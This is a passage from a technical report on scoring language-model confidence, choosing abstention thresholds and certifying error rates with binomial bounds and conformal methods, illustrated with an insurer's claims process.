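Entropy measures how scattered the answers are. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group, and it is zero when all the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, an approach that Alves and Vermeersch trace to work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023. The grouping can change the entropy a good deal. Ten samples in the proportions of the windscreen example have an entropy of 1.28 (with natural logarithms) when grouped by exact wording, but 0.80 when "Pay the claim" and "Approve payment" count as one answer.

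Small samples overstate agreement. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group among ten samples will hold 62% of them on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) draws 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models. One of its two estimates avoids the bias by finding the largest group in half of the samples and measuring that group's share in the other half.

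Generating fifty answers per question is practical mainly in research. Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy usually takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method needs only the model's text output, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

That weakness seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. Hayes and colleagues drew five samples from a small stand-in model, which gave an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance. Since a stand-in may be uncertain about different questions than the model under test, they also sampled directly from one open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy and several related measures stayed near chance on the hard questions, and drawing more samples did not help. The same code worked as expected on easy questions with short answers. A stronger model might behave differently,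 but an operator should test sample agreement on difficult cases before paying for the extra samples.

### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch built theirs in this way:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and label each reply right or wrong.
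2. Record the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the reply. Only this position can draw on the whole question and answer.
3. Fit a weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in that state, plus one constant, so that σ(w · z + b) best predicts the labels. Here z is the standardised hidden state, and σ is the same function as in Platt scaling.
4. Apply the formula to each new answer.

The probe leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computation to each answer. Running the model over all the training and test questions took six hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the probe took under two minutes. Getting the labels is the main difficulty. The researchers had about 88,000 questions with reference answers, which few companies could match for their own work. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

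A model's hidden states may hold more information about its confidence than it can report. Kumaran and colleagues found that the token probabilities and stated confidence of the models they studied each captured only part of a richer internal signal.

### Classifiers that read only the text

For a closed model, an operator can train a classifier on past questions and answers, with each answer labeled right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch used a standard text encoder to convert the source passage, question and answer into lists of numbers, then trained three kinds of classifier on them. At run time, this method takes one pass through a small encoder.

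Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned an entire language model to estimate whether a response is correct. Their system, Pinocchio, takes the question and the response and assigns probabilities to two tokens, one meaning correct and the other incorrect. Its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. A version one-tenth the size kept 99% of that performance.

Pinocchio tended to rank right answers above wrong ones even on 397 test questions that some models got right and others got wrong, which suggests that its scores reflect more than the difficulty of the question. Removing hedges such as "maybe" from every response hardly changed its AUROC, and adding them lowered it by less than 0.02, so it wasn't relying only on those words either.

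Giving Pinocchio the names of the benchmark a question came from and the model that answered it raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.863, but a live system may lack this information. On thirteen models absent from its training, its AUROC averaged 0.814. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated for four open models among these, with ECEs between 0.21 and 0.30, but about 100 labelled answers per model were enough to reduce the ECEs to between 0.05 and 0.08.

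Good training data needs many wrong answers, and strong models give too few on easy questions. Hayes and colleagues therefore chose benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%, and added answers from weaker models. The average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649 when the training data had answers from only four strong models, and 0.814 when it also had answers from three weaker ones. An insurer whose model is right 98% of the time would also have too few wrong answers, and could probably collect more from an older model.

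### Eight scores on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch ran most of these methods on the same model and questions, which makes theirs a useful comparison. For each score, they asked how many answers a system could release without review if the released answers had to reach a given accuracy. The table shows six of their eight scores, omitting the two weaker text-only classifiers.

| Score | Access needed | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% | At 95%, unseen datasets |
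|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Model internals | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Best text-only classifier | Text | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Decision model (Laya) | Text | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Judge | Text | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

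At a target of 90%, the first three scores perform similarly. At 95%, the probe releases almost three times as many answers as the next-best score, because too many of the answers that the other scores rank highest are wrong. The probe also makes better use of reviewers, since 43% of the answers it held back at the 95% target were wrong, compared with 24% for the text-only classifier and 19% in a random sample.

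Setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence released no answers at any accuracy target. The score took only eight distinct values, and even the answers with the highest score were less than 90% accurate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07, among the lowest in the test, so an operator who selected a score by calibration could easily have chosen this one, even though it was useless for deciding which answers to release.

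Choosing a threshold and measuring coverage on the same answers can make a score look better than it is. To check for this, the researchers set thresholds on 90% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The probe still met every target, with almost unchanged coverage. One of the text-only classifiers, set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

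The last column covers 8,724 questions from six datasets not used in training, including biomedical and school textbook questions. Gemma got 65% of these right. The probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its coverage fell to 20.7%, a third of what it had been. Even that is a best case, because the researchers picked the new threshold using the correct answers to the new questions. Both the model's accuracy and the pattern of scores changed, and the data do not separate their effects.

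These results may not carry over to other systems, because they all come from one small, compressed model. That model also served as the judge and produced the stated confidence, and larger models may well do better at both. About 98% of the main test came from a single dataset, SQuAD, in which the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. That task is much closer to finding the invoice total in a claim than to deciding whether the policy covers the claim. The only other dataset in the main test, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions and supplies no passage. On its 164 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe's advantage is therefore well supported for reading comprehension but unproven for questions that must be answered without a passage. The study also left out sampling methods because of the computation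 they require. Egen AI, a consulting company that employs both researchers, funded the study.

### Scoring each claim separately

A long answer can be partly right, and averaging the confidence scores of its statements can hide a doubtful one. Suppose the insurer's model drafts a letter with four factual statements, three with a 0.95 chance of being correct and one with a 0.40 chance. The average is 0.81, so the letter would pass an average-score threshold of 0.80. A threshold on the lowest score would stop the letter and show the reviewer which statement to check.

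Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a process with five stages:

1. The model writes its answer and, optionally, several more samples.
2. A second model splits the answer into short statements of at most 15 words that make sense on their own.
3. A verifier checks each statement. It can be a language model, a document search or a web search.
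4. The system turns the result into a score for each statement, and can blend in the share of the sampled answers that contain the same statement.
5. Temperature or Platt scaling adjusts these scores, and the system combines them into one score for the whole answer if it needs one.

The cost grows with the number of statements and samples, though the process can run on text alone.

For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the method was much better calibrated than ordinary temperature scaling (ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096) but worse at finding errors than the simpler score (AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.765). On TruthfulQA, whose questions involve misconceptions and false premises, its ECE rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. GPT-4o was confidently wrong about these questions, and checks that relied on the model's own confidence were wrong too.

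Abbasli and colleagues recommend an active check for such questions, such as searching for outside evidence or cross-examining the model with follow-up questions to find contradictions. Cross-examination reduced GPT-4o's ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.112, but a small Mistral model's ECE on the same questions was 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. Outside evidence seems safer because it need not contain the model's misconceptions.

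### Training a model to be calibrated

The developer of a model can also change what training rewards. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can never hurt, so training encourages guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention costs nothing. For an answer with a probability q of being right, answering is then worthwhile only if:

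q − k(1 − q) > 0, which means q > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and with k = 9, only when it is at least 90% sure.

A developer can train a model to state its confidence accurately by subtracting the Brier score from the reward, since the model then does best by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) would be a poor substitute, because a model could get a perfect score by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

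Hayes and colleagues describe two examples of training models to signal uncertainty. Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words, including on questions unlike those used in the training. R-Tuning builds training examples that teach a model to answer questions within its knowledge and decline the rest. Both methods require the right to train the model, so customers of closed models depend on the developer to use them. Ordinary training can also worsen calibration, as it did for some open models when their developers trained them to follow instructions.

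### Guessing and abstaining

A model that can decline to answer applies its own confidence threshold, even if no one sees a score. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether such decisions depend on confidence. They recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or subject matter did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

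One experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the confidence of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The method starts with the difference between the model's average hidden states on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not. Adding this difference to the hidden state during new questions made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between abstaining and the real answers. This is good evidence that confidence causes abstention in Gemma 3, although both Gemma 3 and GPT-4o are well behind the current frontier.

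A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still do so poorly. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, the model got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined the other 566. Abstaining avoided 229 errors but lost 337 correct answers, and accuracy on the answered questions rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt had urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Still, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 must be able to select a more accurate set of 434 answers, so an operator with access to the token probabilities would have done better to apply a threshold to them directly.

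Telling a model which threshold to use is also unreliable. The first instruction to abstain below a given confidence had almost no effect on Gemma 3, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings before choosing one that worked. An operator who wants a dependable threshold should have ordinary software apply it to a recorded score.

For current models, the best public evidence on guessing comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

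hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the lowest guessing rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other leading models guess much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The 92% is consistent with the near-certainty GPT-5.6 Sol expressed in the question-answering test. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October, so the September rates are not directly comparable with those for Gemini 4.

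The most accurate model can still guess more often than less accurate ones. The benchmark's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, amounts to the percentage of answers right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. That implies a hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest.

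Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and Carbon is better otherwise. A ranking by accuracy doesn't account for the harm done by wrong answers. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, but an operator can't tell from that position alone how often the model guesses.

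### Agents and long chains of steps

Most of the evidence above concerns single answers. An agent takes a series of steps, such as reading a claim, looking up the policy, checking the garage's invoice and issuing a payment, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, the chance of completing the task without a mistake would be the product of the chances of getting each step right. Twenty steps that are each 98% reliable would all go right only 67% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole task, each step would have to be right 99.7% of the time.

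Small calibration errors compound in the same way. Suppose each of an agent's steps has a confidence score of 0.99 but is right only 97% of the time. Over 20 steps, the scores imply an 82% chance of success, but the true chance is 54%.

Real errors are rarely independent, so the product can be too high or too low. It can be too high when an agent opens the wrong customer's policy and then carries out every later step perfectly, with high scores throughout. It can be too low when an agent runs into an error message but goes back and fixes the cause. Averaging the step scores is no better, because one bad step has little effect on the average when there are many routine ones. Abbasli and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Scores for the many intermediate statements diluted the score for the final answer, so the researchers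 suggest scoring only the final part.

An operator can score the finished task instead of multiplying step scores. To do this, the operator collects past runs, labels each as a success or a failure, and fits the score to those labels. Each 20-step run yields only one label, so the data build up slowly. A score for the finished task also comes too late if the agent has already done something it cannot undo, such as sending money, so the system needs a separate check just before any such step.

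Sampling also becomes harder. Ten runs of a 20-step task take 200 steps, and they must be done in a test environment because live runs could make the insurer pay for the same windscreen ten times.

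## Choosing the threshold, and what a statistical guarantee promises

A confidence score affects what a system does only once someone chooses the threshold for acting on it. An operator who can estimate the cost of errors and reviews can calculate that threshold. Otherwise, the operator has to choose an acceptable error rate and use a sample to show that the threshold achieves it. Statistical guarantees can show this, but only under conditions that live systems often violate.

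### Chow's rule

The calculation goes back to Chow's work on character recognition. Suppose an online retailer uses a model to decide refund requests. A wrong decision costs C, a review by a member of staff costs R, and the model's proposal has a probability p of being right. Acting on the proposal unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs R. Acting unchecked is cheaper when:

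(1 − p)C < R, which means p > 1 − R/C

With C = $200 and R = $5, the threshold is 0.975. A proposal with a 96% chance of being right has an expected loss of $8, so it is worth paying $5 to check it.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share e of the referred cases wrong, referral costs R + eC, and the rule becomes:

p > 1 − R/C − e

With e = 5%, referral costs $15 and the threshold falls to 0.925. The 96% proposal is now better left unreviewed, because a review would cost $5 and raise the chance of error from 4% to 5%. A retailer that wrongly assumed its reviewers were perfect would pay for reviews that made errors more likely on every request scored between 0.95 and 0.975.

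If the score is not calibrated, the threshold belongs at the score where observed accuracy reaches these levels.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

An operator could try to leave this calculation to the model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The prompt asked the model for its confidence, listed five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and stated payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected payoff than "I don't know" only if p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so p must exceed 0.7.

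The table shows each model's error rate on the questions it answered, with coverage in brackets. The last two columns compare the methods at the same coverage.

| | Ordinary prompt | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | Threshold on stated confidence | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% (97%) | 22.0% (29%) | 32.3% (56%) | 35.5% (56%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% (99.9%) | 32.5% (70%) | 33.0% (71%) | 32.2% (71%) |
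| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% (96%) | 12.1% (0.2%) | 57.1% (45%) | 51.5% (45%) |

The prompt reduced errors in all three models. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being correct and chose according to the payoffs would have had an error rate below 30%, but none of the three did. For GPT-5 mini, an ordinary threshold on the stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour followed the payoffs only loosely, even when they were more extreme. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when at least 99.4% sure. Its error rate was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% under the original penalty. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, it should never have answered, since a right answer earned only 1. It still gave about two thirds of the right answers it was capable of giving, and 28.5% of its answers were wrong.

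These models are small, and stronger ones may follow payoffs better. For now, this result, like Kumaran and colleagues' results with confidence instructions, is a reason to apply the threshold in software.

### Risk-coverage curves

Many operators cannot quantify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. The paper suggests that operators instead look at every available combination of coverage and selective error and choose one.

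To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts labelled cases from the highest score to the lowest and moves the threshold down the list. At each step, the tester plots the error rate of the cases accepted so far against their share of all cases. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point.

The first two columns below come from Geifman and El-Yaniv's test of an image classifier on about 5,000 photographs. The third follows from the other two.

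| Coverage | Selective error | Error rate among the images added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

An operator who can tolerate 3% selective error can accept about 90% of the images. The third column shows the errors added by the last few points of coverage. Selective error rises slowly even when a fifth or more of the newly accepted images are wrong, because it is averaged over all accepted images, including thousands of easy ones.

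Chow's rule applies to these marginal cases. With the retailer's costs and perfect reviewers, accepting more cases is worthwhile only while fewer than 2.5% of the additional ones are wrong. An operator who instead aimed for an average error rate of 2.5% across all accepted cases would end up near the third row, where about 22% of the last images accepted were wrong.

Language models have similar curves. The system in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, combined seven sets of model outputs to check quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith, and abstained where the outputs disagreed most. Withholding 14% of its verdicts raised its accuracy above that of the best published entry, and withholding 44% raised it to 94%. Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false quotation does.

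### Why a threshold can miss its target

A curve estimated from a sample depends partly on chance. If 2% of the claims the insurer accepts are wrong, a test of 100 accepted claims will still show no errors 13% of the time.

Searching for the best threshold adds to the problem, because the search tends to pick a threshold at which the sample happened to contain few errors. This may be why one of Alves and Vermeersch's classifiers missed its target on new answers.

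An exact binomial bound, usually named after Clopper and Pearson, allows for the luck. If m accepted cases contain k errors, the upper bound on the true error rate is the value b that solves:

sum over j from 0 to k of (m choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

The left side is the probability of finding k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. With δ = 0.05, any true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so the operator can rule out such rates with 95% confidence.

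When the sample contains no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. To certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs 0.99^m to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 accepted cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two errors to 628. Only accepted cases count, so at 70% coverage the insurer would have to label about 430 claims to obtain 299.

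This calculation is valid only for a single threshold chosen in advance, because each additional threshold tested is another chance to be misled. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases, and divide δ by the number of steps. With 13 steps, certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence requires 554 error-free accepted cases instead of 299.

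Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids this division. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones as long as each passes, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it tests, and the chance of that is at most δ. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, uses a rule of this kind for language models. However, an unlucky result on the strictest threshold, which has the fewest accepted cases, ends the search immediately.

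### A 2026 method for abstaining with a guarantee

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the binomial bound to any score that a language model can provide. Their method, CIC, works as follows:

1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. Run the model on questions with known answers, record the score of each reply, and label the reply right or wrong.
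3. For each threshold, count the accepted replies and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound using δ/K in place of δ.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most replies while its bound stays at or below the target error rate. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The chosen threshold then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of meeting the error target on new questions like those used to choose it. Dong and Shinnou report that the method kept errors within the target across seven language models.

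The paper's pseudocode tries every observed score as a threshold but uses δ without dividing it by K, so a program that copies it lacks the guarantee that the paper proves. The paper also offers a simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, which is much looser when errors are rare. For 299 cases without an error, it gives 7.1%, compared with 1.0% for the exact bound.

The guarantee also covers only errors that the labelling identifies. Developers often count a free-text answer as right if another model judges that it agrees with the reference answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such criteria can accept incomplete or misleading answers.

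### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less sure. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the right answer fits the model's output. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
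3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets may be too large to be useful.

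Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a known maximum B and must never increase as the system becomes more cautious. The operator calculates the average loss on the n labelled cases at each setting, then picks the least cautious setting for which:

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the next case having the maximum possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

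For abstention, the operator can count a loss of 1 whenever the system acts on a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only remove such losses, so the condition holds. With α = 0.014, the insurer would expect at most 140 unreviewed errors in 10,000 claims. This limits errors as a share of all claims. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* distinguishes that share from the selective error, which is the error rate among the answers given. A limit of 1.4% of all claims allows a selective error of 2% if the threshold accepts 70% of claims, but 14% if it accepts only 10%.

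Selective error does not meet the condition, because a higher threshold can remove right answers and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restores the guarantee by correcting for how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the sample. In a test on photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. The correction is estimated by resampling, and nobody has yet proved that this estimate is reliable.

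### What the guarantee covers

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Share of answer sets that miss the right answer | On average over calibration samples and new cases |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss per case | On average over calibration samples and new cases |
| Binomial bound, corrected for the search | Error rate among accepted cases | For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration samples |

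*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average in the first two rows is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator has only one calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the long-run share of sets containing the right answer averages at least 90% across possible samples, but typically varies by about 3 points from one sample to another. The binomial bound gives a stronger guarantee but usually accepts fewer cases.

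A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which guarantee it provides. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses "conformal risk control" for a threshold certified with the binomial bound rather than for the original algorithm.

All three methods assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. Nothing about a case then depends on whether it came before or after calibration. Independent draws from an unchanging stream of claims meet this condition. The binomial bound also requires independent cases, so 299 near-copies of one claim would not count as 299 cases.

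Like calibration, all three guarantees describe an average, so a particular accepted claim may still have an even chance of being wrong.

### Groups within the average

The same limitation applies to groups. Salem and colleagues set one threshold for a mixture of easier and harder questions, with an error limit of 10%. When the mixture changed, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

Their remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each group and divide δ among the groups. For the two stronger of their three models, this reduced violations to zero in 500 trials on school science questions, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold. On a harder test, the method either accepted nothing or still left some excess error in one group. The amount of labelling also grows quickly with the number of groups. Certifying ten groups at an error rate of 1%,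 with 95% confidence for all ten together, takes 528 error-free accepted cases per group, or 5,280 in all.

The order in which thresholds apply also matters, because once a group's own threshold has accepted its easy cases, the cases left for a general threshold are harder than the group as a whole. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate the general threshold on the leftover cases. An operator has to do the same whenever a rule or a cheaper model handles some cases first.

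Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy on all five, but the worst-performing group gained much less or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

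A threshold has this effect when a model is confident for the wrong reason. One of the five tasks was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then give a confident negative result for a patient who has fluid but no tube, and a higher threshold will remove low-confidence answers while keeping this wrong one. These patients also most need the diagnosis, since they may not have had any treatment.

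Abstaining did improve accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate on all groups before any abstention. This training requires group labels, which developers do not always have.

### When the cases or the model change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability directly, as the unfamiliar questions did for Alves and Vermeersch's probe.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how often certified thresholds fail under shift. They trained two small language models to choose among listed options, then used familiar tasks and two additional ones to set thresholds that would limit selective error to 10%. They tested three training runs of each model in nine changed settings, including new subjects, reworded options and changes in how often each option was correct. The table shows how many of each model's 27 tests exceeded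 the limit, with average selective error in brackets.

| What the system used to decide whether to answer | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score with a certified threshold | 5 (6.4%) | 3 (4.8%) |
| Highest option probability with a certified threshold | 15 (16.0%) | 5 (7.7%) |
| Conformal set containing one answer | 14 (24.5%) | 9 (12.1%) |

The learned score combined several signs of uncertainty, including the number of options and the gap between the top two. Its results were close to what the guarantee allows without any shift, since a threshold certified at 90% confidence may fail 10% of the time. But the runs shared test questions, so the 27 tests are not independent. The conformal sets did badly partly because they limit the share of all sets that miss the right answer, not the error rate among sets with only one answer.

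Even with the learned score, the models often answered when they should have abstained. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that any answer would be wrong, the smaller model still answered 64% of the questions and the larger one 83%.

A change to the model can break the guarantee even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature and the quantization, a way of storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. For one deployed setting, conformal sets calibrated on that setting contained the right answer 90% of the time. When they were calibrated on other settings, the average fell to 64%, and the worst case was 51%. The effect differed widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

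An operator should therefore calibrate the exact version that will run, including any compressed copy kept as a backup. If the version that runs may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one and using the most cautious cut-off, though this produces larger sets.

One way to handle a change in the mix of cases is to reweight the calibration sample. Suppose storm damage made up 5% of the insurer's calibration claims and now makes up 40% of new ones. The insurer can count each old storm claim 8 times and every other old claim 0.63 times to match the new mix. Angelopoulos notes that weights of this kind extend conformal guarantees to changed distributions. This works only if the weights are right and the model is as accurate on each type of claim as before, and it cannot account for types of claim missing from the old sample. Weighting also leaves the insurer with less evidence,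 because 1,000 old claims weighted this way are only about as informative as 280 unweighted ones.

Monitoring can show when to change the threshold. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, monitors of the model's confidence and of the inputs almost never detected changes that affected only the frequencies of the right answers. A check on how often the model chose each answer detected 95% to 99% of these changes after about 37 cases, and raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm usually reduced the share of streams over the error limit, but not always by enough. On general-knowledge questions, the share fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. In one other setting, it rose from 20% to 38%.

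Recalibrating on new labelled cases restores the guarantee if the new situation lasts, but small samples limit how well this works. After training the models further on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds with 160 cases per task. On one task, the larger model then answered 67% of questions with a 3.5% error rate. On another, it answered only 7%, and 27% of those answers were wrong, well above the 10% target.

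### Feedback, and random audits of accepted cases

A threshold also affects which labels an operator gets. The insurer's reviewers determine the right answer only for claims below the threshold, and nobody checks the rest. In the insurer's daily figures, the model was wrong on 29% of the referred claims and 2% of the accepted ones. Recalibrating on the reviewed claims alone would make the model look much worse than it is, and would provide no evidence about the unchecked claims. Fraudsters may also learn which kinds of claim pass without review and send more of them.

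The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted cases. The sample must be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious claims will find a higher error rate than the average and may miss errors that look normal. If the insurer audits 1% of its 7,000 daily accepted claims, reviewers have 70 claims to read each day on top of the usual 3,000.

After five days, they will have checked 350 accepted claims. They should find about 7 errors if 2% of accepted claims are wrong, and about 17 or 18 if the rate has risen to 5%. An alarm set at 14 errors would go off in only about 1% of five-day periods at the normal 2% rate, and would catch the rise to 5% more than 80% of the time. But at the 5% rate, about 1,750 wrong decisions would already have gone through in those five days, so audits limit the damage from a change but don't prevent it. Checking 5% of accepted claims would give the same evidence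 in one day, but would require 350 reviews a day.

The audited claims also give the insurer the labels it needs to recalibrate. The insurer can combine them with the reviewed claims and weight each group to account for the share it checked, so that the combined sample represents the whole stream again.

### Rare, costly errors

Even if the insurer certifies an error rate below 1%, the remaining errors could all be wrongful refusals costing £10,000 each, an average of up to £100 per claim. To certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the insurer would need 2,995 accepted claims without an error, or 29,956 for a rate below 1 in 10,000.

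Conformal risk control can measure losses in money, but its formula then requires a large sample. Suppose the insurer wants an expected loss of at most £5 per claim and the worst error costs £10,000. The formula includes the term B/(n + 1), where B is the worst loss and n is the number of claims in the sample. That term exceeds £5 unless the sample has at least 1,999 claims, even if none of them shows a loss.

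The insurer can reduce that number by limiting what an unchecked error can cost. If a person reviews every claim on which a mistake could cost more than £500, whatever its score, B falls to £500 and the minimum sample to 99 claims. The insurer can also audit a larger share of the more expensive claims that remain, provided it chooses them at random within each price band and weights the results to account for the different sampling rates. Neither measure helps with claims whose cost the insurer has misjudged, such as a cheap windscreen claim that is part of an organised fraud.

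## Passing doubtful cases to a rule or another model

When an output's confidence score falls below the threshold, the operator can send the case to human reviewers, but this is usually the most expensive option. Software can instead apply a fixed rule, take a cautious default action, ask for more information, look something up and try again, or call a stronger model.

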